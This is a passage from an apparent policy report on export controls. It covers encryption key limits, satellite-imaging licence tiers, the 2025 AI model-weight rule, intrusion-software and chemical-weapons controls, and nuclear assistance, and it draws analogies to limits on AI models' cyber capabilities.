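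In July 1998 the machine found the key in a public contest after 56 hours, testing about 88.8 billion keys a second. The result was somewhat lucky, because the machine had searched only 24.8 per cent of the possible keys, and an attacker has to search half of them on average. The previous record was 39 days, set by tens of thousands of computers working together over the internet. The table shows how long the EFF's machine would have taken to find keys of other lengths.

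| Key length | Number of possible keys | Average search at 88.8 billion keys a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 4.7 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 3.3 years |
| 90 bits | 1.2 × 10^27 | 220 million years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 6 × 10^19 years |

A 40-bit key therefore gave a foreign customer almost no protection against anyone with such a machine. The NSA official estimated that the Cray would take 7,000 years to break a 64-bit key. The EFF's machine would take 3.3 years and cost less than a tenth as much, because the EFF had designed its chips for this one task.

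The government needed to set the limit at a key length that its own agencies could break but ordinary criminals could not. A 64-bit limit still met that need. The EFF estimated that doubling the spending would roughly double the speed, so an agency that spent $250 million could have broken a 64-bit key in a little over a day. But falling hardware prices would keep making keys easier for others to break, and a small non-profit could already break 56-bit keys.

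The number also didn't measure what foreigners could get elsewhere. DES was a published standard, and by December 1997 it was in 281 foreign products. The EFF published the complete design of its machine only in a printed book, because export rules might have made it a crime to put the design on the internet. The EFF took orders from anywhere in the world, so a foreign engineer could buy the book and build the machine.

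The rules already made exceptions for some users and functions. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), banks could generally get approval for strong encryption in their internal communications, and so could American-controlled firms abroad. Products made specifically for banking transactions could use keys of any length. In 1998 the administration made similar exceptions for insurers, medical users and online merchants.

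On 14 January 2000 the Commerce Department stopped using key length as the main criterion for limiting encryption exports. Companies could now export encryption of any strength to private customers in every country except seven that the United States accused of supporting terrorism, according to the department's *Administration Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000). They still had to submit most products for government review before export, but could ship to private customers 30 days after submitting a complete request unless the government objected. A company could lengthen the key in a product the government had already reviewed if a company officer certified that nothing else had changed.

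Companies still needed a licence to sell specialised encryption products to foreign governments, but not to sell them retail ones. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) classified products as "retail" based on their functions, sales volume, distribution and need for support. Companies could also put freely available source code on the internet if they told the government where it was. The administration said the changes would promote electronic commerce and privacy while supporting law enforcement. It is unclear how much the EFF's demonstration contributed to the changes, but it made the old limits much harder to defend.

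### What a temporary delay is worth

The National Research Council, which had discussed the encryption controls with senior officials, concluded that their two main purposes were to delay the spread of strong encryption and to give the government information. Companies had to show their products to the government before exporting them. Senior intelligence officials never expected to stop the spread permanently. The repeated increases in the computer limits don't prove that those controls failed either, since keeping a rival one generation behind may be useful even if the rival eventually gets every generation of machines.

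The best historical evidence on the effect of export controls comes from CoCom, a committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that CoCom's effect became clear when the bloc collapsed and outsiders saw how poor the bloc's technology was. Central planning must explain some of that, so it is hard to know how much the controls contributed. CoCom could also stop a member from exporting, whereas its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, leaves the decision to each government, so one member may sell what another has refused to sell.

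The value of a delay depends on what it protects and whom it burdens. In 1998, GAO recommended that the Defense Department study how countries of concern used computers at different performance levels, but the department had not done so by the end of 2000. Without such a study, officials could estimate roughly when a computer would become widely available, but not what delaying access for another year would prevent.

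The computer controls may have cost American industry fairly little. In 2004 it exported $780 million worth of computers and components to China, about 3 per cent of its worldwide exports of those goods, although this figure doesn't include sales that the controls prevented. Encryption limits did more serious harm because they left legitimate users with weaker protection. The EFF notes that the National Research Council's experts had clearances to examine the government's secret evidence and still recommended a gradual move towards broad use of encryption. Their recommendation is fairly strong evidence against delaying that move much longer, but the earlier delay could still have been worthwhile.

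### Satellite images

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), an agency of the Commerce Department, licenses American companies that photograph the Earth from space. In 2019 it proposed to classify their satellites as low-risk or high-risk using fixed technical criteria. Companies objected that almost every commercial system would count as high-risk.

In the final rule, *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), NOAA asks whether anyone else can supply substantially the same unenhanced data, instead of using such a list. Unenhanced data is data without the further processing that makes it more useful.

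| Tier | Who else can supply the data | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A source outside US licensing, such as a foreign company | Only the minimum that the law requires |
| 2 | Only other American licensees | The operator must limit its imaging when the government orders it to, and needs the owner's consent for detailed images of another satellite |
| 3 | Nobody | The same as tier 2, with the possibility of temporary conditions designed for that system |

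The rule reflects how much of their lead American companies had lost. In 2006 there were roughly 29 foreign imaging systems. By 2020 foreign operators had launched or planned more than 250 others, and over 40 countries besides the United States had such satellites. A government order to stop photographing a military base works if every capable satellite has an American licence, but when a foreign company can sell the same picture, the order mainly loses the American company a customer.

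Radar satellites show how the new rule differs from a fixed limit. American licences didn't allow radar images with a resolution finer than 0.5 metres, while some foreign competitors were selling images at 0.24 metres. Under the old approach, NOAA could have changed the limit to 0.24, but American companies would only have matched their competitors, and could have fallen behind again if one offered finer images. Under the new rule, an American system at 0.24 metres belongs in tier 1 if foreign companies sell substantially the same data. A system at, say, 0.15 metres might start in tier 3 and move to tier 1 when a foreign company caught up, without the government having to write a new limit into the regulations.

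Officials still need figures for the comparison, and they publish foreign benchmarks in documents such as NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering Q2 2023* (2023). They also have to decide what counts as "substantially the same". The Commerce Department can put a system in a different tier if the Defense or State Department has security or foreign-policy concerns.

The rule's main weakness is that availability doesn't measure harm. An image that helps someone plan an attack is just as dangerous when a second company sells it. NOAA accepts this because it can't prevent the harm by restricting only American companies. But a foreign source may be more expensive, or may refuse customers whom an American company would serve, so restricting American companies could still keep images from some people.

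The rule also limits temporary conditions in tier 3 to one year, though the department that asked for them can get two one-year extensions if it makes a good enough case. After three years, only a request from the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State can prolong them. The temporary conditions are meant to give the government time to adapt its operations, for instance by moving or concealing equipment before sharper images go on sale. Earlier licences restricted the companies permanently. NOAA has since lifted conditions on tier 3 systems that kept companies from selling their full capabilities to the public, according to Breaking Defense. The licensing rules were still in force in August 2026.

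A similar rule for AI models would not need a fixed score. GPT-6 Astra would start in the equivalent of tier 3 if no other model could match its cyber skills. It would move to tier 2 if only other American providers matched it, and to tier 1 once an open-weight model did, perhaps within months. Anthropic already makes this kind of comparison when it decides which flaws Fable 5 may look for.

Hosted models are also like satellites because the operator keeps the system and supplies only its output. The government can therefore order a satellite operator to stop selling some images. The computer controls gave officials much less power after a sale because the buyer had the machine.

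### The 2025 control on model weights

In January 2025 the Commerce Department went back to a fixed number, requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule also applied to certain weights produced abroad. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* explains that the department also warned cloud companies that a foreign company could get around the rule by having its American subsidiary order a model's training in the United States and then receive the weights.

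A developer can calculate how many operations a training run will need before it begins. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach the limit of 10^26, while 10,000 such chips running at full speed would take about 116 days. But if better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of skill, a model that once required 10^26 operations will require only 5 × 10^25, and its developer won't need a licence. A fixed limit would therefore let through more capable models each year.

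The count also left out the computation a model uses to answer a question, which can improve its answers considerably. The MTOPS limit had a similar gap, because it covered each computer but not what a buyer could do with several.

Open-weight models were exempt, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. The exemption made practical sense, but it meant that an American company that needed a licence to send its weights to a single foreign partner could avoid the requirement by publishing them for everyone. Most developers of leading closed models have strong commercial reasons not to do that. The exemption was more useful to foreign buyers, who could download an open model without needing anything from the restricted companies.

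Hosted access was another gap. The June 2026 order against Anthropic tried to close it, but named two models instead of setting a threshold.

The 2025 rule was open for public comment until 15 May of that year (Mince, 2025, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*). The Trump administration did not enforce the control on model weights and removed it in November 2026, before anyone had raised its limit.

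## Export limits set by function or purpose: intrusion software and toxic chemicals

Some export limits also depend on what a product does or what its buyer intends to do with it. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control hacking tools, defined by their function. The definition covered so many defensive tools that the United States took eight years to put a version of it into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead limits toxic chemicals according to their intended purpose, and "catch-all" controls apply a similar idea to unlisted goods.

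### What the 2013 definition covered

During the Arab Spring, it emerged that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) recounts how the British and French governments then negotiated the new control. According to Just Security, the drafters had in mind products such as FinFisher, which its maker marketed to secret police agencies.

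Under the definition, intrusion software must meet two conditions. First, it must avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus software, or defeat protective countermeasures, such as a sandbox. Second, it must extract or change data, or alter a program's normal course to allow "the execution of externally provided instructions". Debuggers and a few other engineering tools are exempt.

Wassenaar's members controlled the products that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They left the software itself uncontrolled, apparently because researchers need to exchange samples of it. Access Now, a digital-rights group, thinks people misunderstood the rules partly because the rules define intrusion software but do not control it.

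Defensive software often works the same way as an attack. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security...*, give the example of Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts a program's normal execution so that engineers can monitor, debug or patch it. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by altering the operating system's normal execution, and protected users before Microsoft offered its own firewall. The Wassenaar definition of intrusion software also affected research on programs that write exploits automatically, which help engineers decide which flaws to fix first. Leaving the exploits uncontrolled didn't help much, because researchers also need to share the tools that produce them.

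Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling software that secretly sends data out of a computer without the informed permission of its user or administrator. This definition would describe spyware much better, but it would miss programs that only destroy data. The control would also depend on permission, which an official can't always establish by reading the code.

### The 2015 proposal and the 2017 exemptions

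The US Commerce Department proposed how to apply the control in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. The department said that the control covered penetration-testing products and unpublished research on software flaws. It would normally have refused a licence for anything that supported zero-day exploits, including tools for demonstrating a newly discovered flaw. The department admitted that it didn't know what effect the rule would have, and asked companies how it would affect their research.

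Google (2015) replied that it might need tens of thousands of licences, because the rule could cover e-mails, bug reports and conversations between its staff in different countries. Two Google employees argued that nobody should need a licence to report a bug to get it fixed, as iTnews' *Google joins chorus against infosec export controls proposal* reported. This was the best argument against the proposal, because the flaw stays open to attackers while a researcher waits for a licence.

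The department received almost 300 comments and withdrew the proposal. In March 2016 the Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, said the United States would try to remove the intrusion-software controls from the Wassenaar list. The other 40 members would not even accept narrower wording that December, but they agreed to changes a year later.

The new text controls products for the "command and control" of intrusion software, rather than any product that operates it or communicates with it. It excludes products that only provide basic software updates, and exempts technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for getting it fixed, or analysing it with them, in order to fix it.

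This exemption made a control based on function also depend on the user and the purpose. A researcher can tell a software maintainer how to exploit a flaw in the software, but would still need authorisation to send the same explanation to a broker who resells exploits to spies. The broad definition of intrusion software remained, however, and Hinck thought it unclear what would happen to legitimate security tools that people use for neither exempt activity.

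### A licence exception based on user and destination

The United States adopted the revised control in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. The department created an exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), to avoid impeding research and incident response (Federal Register, 2021). The table summarises who can receive a controlled intrusion tool under ACE, based on eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*.

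| Recipient | Does ACE remove the need for a licence? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in an embargoed country, such as Iran | No |
| A government body of a country of concern, such as China or Saudi Arabia | No, with narrow exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
| A private organisation in China or another country under the stricter controls | Only if it is a bank, insurer, medical institution or US subsidiary, or for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
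| Most others | Yes |

"Government" includes anyone acting on a government's behalf, and any utility or transport company in which the government holds at least 25 per cent of the voting shares or can appoint most of the board. A Saudi software company can therefore receive a tool without a licence, but the Saudi interior ministry can't. This fits the main concern behind the original control in 2013, which was governments that spied on their own citizens.

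Nobody may use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient will use the tool on a computer system without its owner's authorisation. This limit applies only to listed cybersecurity items, although Mayer Brown (2021) calls it a "catch-all restriction". Many testing tools also use encryption and fall under the older encryption rules, so exporters could have avoided the restriction by relying on the exception for encryption products. The department added a matching limit to that exception in May 2022, according to Mayer Brown's *BIS Revises Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Used for Malicious Cyber Activity* (2022).

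*EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022), from BIS, the department's export-control bureau, shows how narrow the control has become. It doesn't cover scanners that find flaws without exploiting them, or testing tools that don't try to avoid detection. It doesn't cover even unpublished exploits, because it applies to the platforms that deliver and direct them. This lets defenders exchange exploits quickly, but it also means the control doesn't stop a company from selling a single powerful exploit abroad. Separate rules on military goods may cover some exploits.

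Small differences in who receives a tool still matter. In an example from BIS, ACE allows an American specialist to train the security staff of a Chinese company. If Chinese officials or their consultants also attend, the specialist may need a licence for the same session.

### Purpose as part of the definition of a chemical weapon

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, instead sets limits by purpose. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Every toxic chemical and every ingredient for making one counts as a chemical weapon, unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.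 Armed forces may also use toxic substances for purposes that don't depend on their toxicity, such as fuelling rockets.

Chlorine, for example, is used to purify drinking water, but it counts as a chemical weapon when an air force intends to drop it on a town. In 2023, investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty, concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on Douma in 2018, killing 43 people.

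Chlorine isn't on any of the Convention's three lists, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both inks and mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, and a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year must declare its production.

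The Convention's ban covers far more than the chemicals listed in its schedules. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, none of the schedules named Novichoks. States added them to Schedule 1 only in 2020, but using one as a weapon had always violated the Convention. A ban limited to listed chemicals would not have covered Novichoks until the list was updated.

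The types and quantities of chemicals a buyer orders are evidence of its intention, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose a town of 100,000 people uses 200 litres of water per person per day and adds two milligrams of chlorine to each litre. It needs 40 kilograms of chlorine a day, or about 15 tonnes a year, so an order for 200 tonnes would need an explanation. Checking quantities is much less effective for nerve agents, because an amount normal for research may be enough for an assassination.

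The Convention also requires a written statement from the government of a country outside the treaty before a company exports a Schedule 3 chemical there. The government must certify the quantity, the use and the end users, and promise that nobody will pass the chemical on. The exporter can check the statement, but a dishonest government can sign a false one.

The number of copies of a software tool that a buyer requests is very weak evidence of how they will use it, because one copy is enough to attack a thousand targets. The type of tool may still be informative, since a firm that asks for a tool to attack hospital software should be able to name a client that runs that software.

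### Catch-all controls on unlisted goods

Catch-all controls apply when a product isn't on a control list but its use or user is a concern. An American company can sell an ordinary air-conditioning unit to most foreign buyers without a licence, but it needs a licence if it knows the unit will go into a nerve-gas factory. The US rules cover uses and users connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and military intelligence in certain countries, among others.

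A company can become subject to such a control if it knows about the forbidden use or user, or if the government informs it that it needs a licence. US law counts awareness of a high probability of such a use or user as knowledge, and officials can infer that awareness if the company deliberately ignored facts or avoided learning them. Commerce informed Anthropic that it needed a licence in a June 2026 letter, which relied partly on the military-intelligence rule. After such a notice, the company doesn't have to investigate, because officials have already made the judgement.

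US guidance lists warning signs, or "red flags", such as a buyer who is unwilling to discuss how it will use a product, orders something that doesn't suit its business, or refuses the installation and training that customers normally want. If there are no red flags, the exporter can generally accept what the customer says. If it notices one, it must make enquiries. It also can't tell its sales staff to avoid asking questions.

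Under the European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, an exporter that knows of a forbidden use must notify its national authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Member states can extend this duty to exporters that only have grounds to suspect such a use. A separate article covers unlisted cyber-surveillance products that may serve internal repression or serious violations of human rights. It addresses the harm that led to the 2013 control on intrusion software, but it applies based on a product's intended use as well as its function.

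A catch-all can cover products that didn't exist when it was written, but it requires companies to make judgements that governments are usually better equipped to make. A large exporter can pay specialists to investigate buyers, while a small one may miss the warning signs or refuse every customer from a country it considers risky.

### One tool and three recipients

Suppose an American security company finds an unknown flaw in the appointment-booking program the hospital uses. It writes a tool that sends an exploit past the program's defences on a test computer, directs the exploit and records whether it worked. The tool is unpublished and uses no encryption. Three organisations ask for it: the private company in China that maintains the program, a testing firm in Germany, and a Chinese military-intelligence agency. The table shows the likely results, including under a purpose test for software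 modelled on the one for chemicals.

| Rule | Maintainer in China | Testing firm in Germany | Military-intelligence agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 US proposal | Licence, normally refused | Licence, normally refused | Licence, normally refused |
| Current US control with ACE | No licence if the aim is to fix the flaw | No licence | Licence |
| Purpose test modelled on the Convention | Allowed | Allowed for authorised tests | Banned if the agency intends an attack |
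| US catch-all, if the company sends only the exploit | No licence | No licence | Licence if the company knows who the user is |

Under the 2015 proposal, the company would have needed to know only what its tool does and the tool's destination country. It could know both without learning anything about the recipient, so the proposal treated all three recipients alike.

To use ACE, the company must also know whether the recipient is part of a government or works for one, and whether it is responsible for fixing the flaw. The company can check this fairly easily for the maintainer by comparing the request with the security contact that the program's developers publish, and by looking up the maintainer's owners. It has less control over what happens next. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required software makers to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, so the report may reach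 the Chinese state even if the maintainer is honest.

The company doesn't have to prove that the German firm's tests are authorised, but it can't ignore signs that they aren't. It could ask for the contract and call the client whose systems the firm plans to test. If the rule depended on purpose, these checks would matter much more, because authorisation would decide whether the transfer was legal. Anthropic demands extensive evidence from testing firms, but it doesn't ask for proof of authorisation for each new target. If the testing firm were in China, ACE would usually not apply unless the firm was helping to get a particular flaw fixed. BIS says that a general wish to improve a customer's security isn't enough.

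An intelligence agency is unlikely to apply under its own name. If it sets up a front company in Germany, ACE allows the transfer unless the American company notices something suspicious. The catch-all has the same weakness. The 2015 proposal would have handled this case better, because officials would have reviewed the sale to Germany and might have had intelligence about the buyer. But they would also have had to review every honest request, including the maintainer's, while the hospital's software remained open to attack.

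If the company keeps the tool on its own servers in the United States and lets foreign customers use it remotely, the control wouldn't apply, because BIS says that running penetration-testing software remotely from an American server isn't an export. The same reasoning helps providers of hosted AI models. A general-purpose model such as Fable 5 probably isn't "specially designed" to generate intrusion software anyway, though GPT-6 Cyber is a less clear case.

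The government might be able to restrict a model's harmful output without treating the model as a controlled item. If a model writes an exploit and the provider sends it to a customer abroad, the exploit is software crossing a border. It isn't on the list of cybersecurity items, but the catch-all could apply if the provider knew that the customer worked for a foreign military-intelligence agency. The provider would still have to find out who the customer was. Its retained records might help, but they might also make it harder to claim later that it hadn't known.

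## Nuclear assistance without enrichment and reprocessing

States that export nuclear technology share most of it for peaceful use but hold back enrichment and reprocessing, two processes that can produce the material for a bomb. The restriction resembles Anthropic's limits on exploit writing, since the recipient gets a broad capability without its most dangerous function. It has lasted long enough for political scientists to test whether it works, and they disagree about whether ordinary help with reactors and training also brings a country closer to a weapon.

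### What suppliers share and what they withhold

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, all members except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV guarantees their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Suppliers train their scientists, provide radioactive isotopes for medicine and help them build reactors.

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors and to about 90 per cent for weapons, and the same centrifuges can do both. Plutonium forms in a reactor's uranium fuel, but it stays mixed with highly radioactive waste until a reprocessing plant separates it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*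 ranks separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium as the two most worrying dual-use nuclear materials. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) reports that, under international rules, 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium counts as enough for a basic bomb.

A country can run reactors without enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel if it buys its fuel abroad, but it then depends on its suppliers. Developing states have complained that export controls infringe their right to peaceful technology, and Maletta (2025) describes how they have taken the complaint to the UN General Assembly. They can cite Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which can cover enrichment and reprocessing plants, but a government that wants a bomb can cite it too. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, identifies Iran as the most recent state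 to use the treaty to justify such plants.

### CIRUS and the test of 1974

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. No international inspectors checked, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not exist until the following year and CIRUS was never under its safeguards before India's 1974 nuclear test.

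CIRUS started up in 1960. It ran on natural uranium, so India did not need enrichment to fuel it. The reactor could produce roughly 7 to 10 kilograms of plutonium a year, about enough for one bomb. India separated the plutonium in its own reprocessing plant at Trombay, near Mumbai, and used it in the device it exploded on 18 May 1974.

The US National Academies note that India stressed the "peaceful" purpose of the test. That claim was more plausible in 1974 than it sounds now, because both superpowers had experimented with nuclear explosions for digging canals and similar work, but such a device could also destroy a city. The suppliers had limited the reactor's purpose but had not explicitly banned all explosives, and they had no effective control over the used fuel.

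### The rules that followed

The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 addressed each of these weaknesses. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a report for Congress, sets out the current rules. Before American companies can export a reactor or its fuel, the United States needs an agreement with the recipient under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The president must submit the agreement to Congress, which has 90 days to review it. Each export then needs its own licence, so an agreement does not guarantee that a particular export will go ahead.

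A recipient outside the five nuclear powers must accept nine conditions unless the president grants an exemption. It may not use what it receives for any nuclear explosive, which rules out India's defence that its 1974 test was a peaceful explosion. It must accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, including those that do not involve American equipment. It also needs American consent to transfer material to another country, or to enrich or reprocess it. The consent requirement also covers plutonium produced in an American-supplied reactor, so a country in India's position could not lawfully separate it without that consent. If the recipient tests a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand the return of the material and equipment.

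Inspectors can normally check only the sites and activities that a government has declared. An Additional Protocol gives them wider powers to look for undeclared sites and activities, and 146 countries had one in force by September 2026. Argentina and Brazil have section 123 agreements with the United States, but neither has an Additional Protocol.

Even perfect inspections can only reveal that a country has diverted nuclear material, not physically prevent it. Before approving reprocessing at a newer plant, American officials must therefore consider whether they would get "timely warning" well before the country could turn the material into a bomb. Used fuel gives them much more time than separated plutonium, because the country would still have to reprocess the fuel.

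American conditions would achieve little if another exporter sold the same plant without them. After the Indian test, the United States brought the main exporters together in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. *The International Atomic Energy Agency and World Nuclear Order* (Scheinman, 1987) says one aim was to keep exporters from using safeguards as a bargaining tool when competing for sales. The group's first guidelines, published in 1978, asked members to exercise restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. Since 2011 the guidelines have also listed criteria for recipients, which must belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply with it, have effective export controls, and accept comprehensive safeguards with an Additional Protocol or, for now, a regional inspection system like the one Argentina and Brazil share. Suppliers of enrichment plants should also try to deliver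 them in a form that the recipient can't copy. The recipient can then produce fuel without learning how to build another plant, much as a customer of one of Anthropic's "constrained products" gets patches without being able to prompt the model.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not legally binding, and governments make exceptions. In 2008 the group exempted India from the requirement for comprehensive safeguards, although India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The US Congress had already exempted cooperation with India from some of the Atomic Energy Act's requirements.

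### How consent works in practice

Japan's case shows how consent can develop from single decisions into standing permission. In August 1978, Japan asked the United States for permission to send used fuel to Britain for reprocessing, the first request under the new American procedure. The American and Japanese governments handled such requests individually until 1988, when a revised agreement gave Japan advance consent for 30 years. An AI provider makes a similar change when it moves from judging each request to vetting the customer. Advance consent saves work and lets the recipient country plan, but the supplier has to predict how that country will behave for decades.

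The United States lets India reprocess material from American-supplied reactors, but only at specific facilities, which must be new, national and under IAEA safeguards. A 2010 arrangement covers two such facilities and lets American officials inspect their physical protection. A third would need a new arrangement, which would go to Congress.

The United Arab Emirates accepted a much stricter condition in 2009, promising to have no enrichment or reprocessing on its territory. An American official called this the "gold standard". According to Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, Taiwan later accepted a similar limit. But the Obama administration decided in 2013 not to require this condition of every partner. Vietnam's 2014 agreement contains only a political statement that the country intends to buy its fuel on international markets.

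American law is less strict about know-how. The energy secretary can authorise companies to share unclassified reactor designs and train foreign staff without a section 123 agreement, and a general authorisation covers some of this work. Whether that is wise depends partly on who is right in the dispute between Kroenig and Matthew Fuhrmann.

### Kroenig's case for the existing line

Kroenig studied which countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000. He classed help as "sensitive" if it involved designing or building a weapon, supplying a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or building enrichment or reprocessing plants. Ordinary reactors, training and fuel services did not count. He required two sources for each case and found 12 recipients.

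His case histories show why such help might matter. An enrichment centrifuge spins at roughly the speed of sound, and inexperienced engineers struggle to keep it from crashing. Iraq tried several enrichment methods between 1981 and 1991 without success. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant worked. Pakistan also received a bomb design, which saved its scientists much of the trial and error.

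Kroenig then used a hazard model to compare countries' risk of acquiring their first nuclear weapon over time. The table shows how many times higher the risk was for countries that had received sensitive assistance. The ranges follow from his published standard errors.

| Countries compared | Relative risk | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| 156 countries, without adjustment | 28 | 4 to 179 |
| 156 countries, adjusted for wealth, industry, rivalries and other factors | 8 | 2.3 to 28 |
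| 18 countries with weapons programmes, with the same adjustments | 4.4 | 1.1 to 17 |
| 48 countries, after matching recipients with similar non-recipients | 13 | 1.7 to 96 |

The third row is probably the most informative, because countries that want a bomb are more likely to look for help with one. Comparing only countries with weapons programmes partly accounts for this, and the estimated effect falls by almost half. Matching deals with other differences, such as whether a country had a long-running rival. Before matching, recipients had one in 76 per cent of the years Kroenig studied, compared with 27 per cent for other countries. After matching, the figures were 77 and 74 per cent. But Kroenig couldn't match countries on how badly their leaders wanted a bomb.

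The ranges are wide because the result depends on very few cases. Only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only China, Israel and Pakistan did so after receiving sensitive assistance. The result held when Kroenig removed any one of them, but was no longer statistically significant when he removed any two. Most recipients did not get a bomb during the period. Japan, for example, received French help with reprocessing from 1971. North Korea, which received Pakistani help in the 1990s, tested its first device in 2006, after the study's end date.

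Kroenig also tested whether help building research or power reactors made weapons more likely. The relationship was negative in every model and statistically significant in some. He suggests that the treaty's bargain may be working, with countries giving up the chance of a bomb in return for reactors.

### Fuhrmann's case against it

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about ordinary help. Countries that received civil nuclear assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000, and supported the statistics with histories of the Indian and Pakistani programmes.

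He argues that even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raises the risk, and that no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof". A government with trained physicists and a working reactor can expect a weapons programme to cost less, so it may start one in response to a threat that would not have justified starting from nothing.

In *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), four critics responded to Fuhrmann. The two original studies may conflict partly because they counted different things. Fuhrmann counted signed agreements, and a country may sign one and receive very little. When Kroenig checked reactors, he recorded only whether a country had ever received help with one, so a single small research reactor counted as much as years of cooperation. Fuhrmann also defined civil cooperation by its peaceful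 purpose, which could include a reprocessing plant sold to produce reactor fuel. Kroenig would count the same plant as sensitive. If such deals account for much of Fuhrmann's result, it is weaker evidence about reactors and training than it appears.

Suppliers also choose their partners, which makes cause and effect harder to separate. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) found little sign that proliferation concerns determined who got civil agreements. According to Kroenig, strategic interests mattered more. A dangerous neighbour might therefore make a country want a bomb and also prompt an ally to offer it nuclear help. Adjusting statistically for known rivalries only partly solves this problem.

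Miller studied the recipients and found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons or, if already seeking them, to succeed. He accepts that reactors increase technical skill but thinks political effects offset this. Foreign purchases and visible reactors give intelligence agencies more to watch. A country that depends on imported fuel and parts also has more to lose from sanctions.

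This weakens Fuhrmann's argument about power stations more than his argument about nuclear assistance in general. Miller counts only programmes that generate electricity or build reactors for that purpose, and CIRUS generated no electricity. So few countries have ever acquired weapons that a real effect could also exist without producing a significant difference in the data.

### Whether withholding the function is enough

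If Kroenig is right about both kinds of help, suppliers should tightly restrict help with enrichment and reprocessing but can be generous with other nuclear assistance. If Fuhrmann is right, they also have to decide which countries should get reactors and training, however well they guard enrichment and reprocessing plants.

India is a difficult case for the existing line. It isn't among Kroenig's 12 recipients because he doesn't count a research reactor as sensitive assistance. Yet the CIRUS research reactor produced the plutonium for India's first nuclear test, and India did the reprocessing itself. Kroenig's results suggest why some countries can do this. Countries with a domestic steel industry and a large electricity supply had about 31 times the risk of acquiring weapons, a much larger difference than sensitive assistance made. Withholding a reprocessing plant is therefore likely to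 delay a poor country with few engineers much longer than an industrialised one.

The evidence supports keeping the restriction on sensitive technology, because the case histories show how that technology saves a weapons programme years of work. The evidence for restricting all civil assistance is weaker, since the studies conflict and most countries with reactors have never built a bomb. Fuhrmann's finding about security threats suggests a narrower policy, in which suppliers could check a country's rivalries and intentions before giving it reactors and advanced training, while helping others freely. Suppliers would also have to consider whether help with electricity may free funds for weapons, a concern that foreign-aid donors face too.

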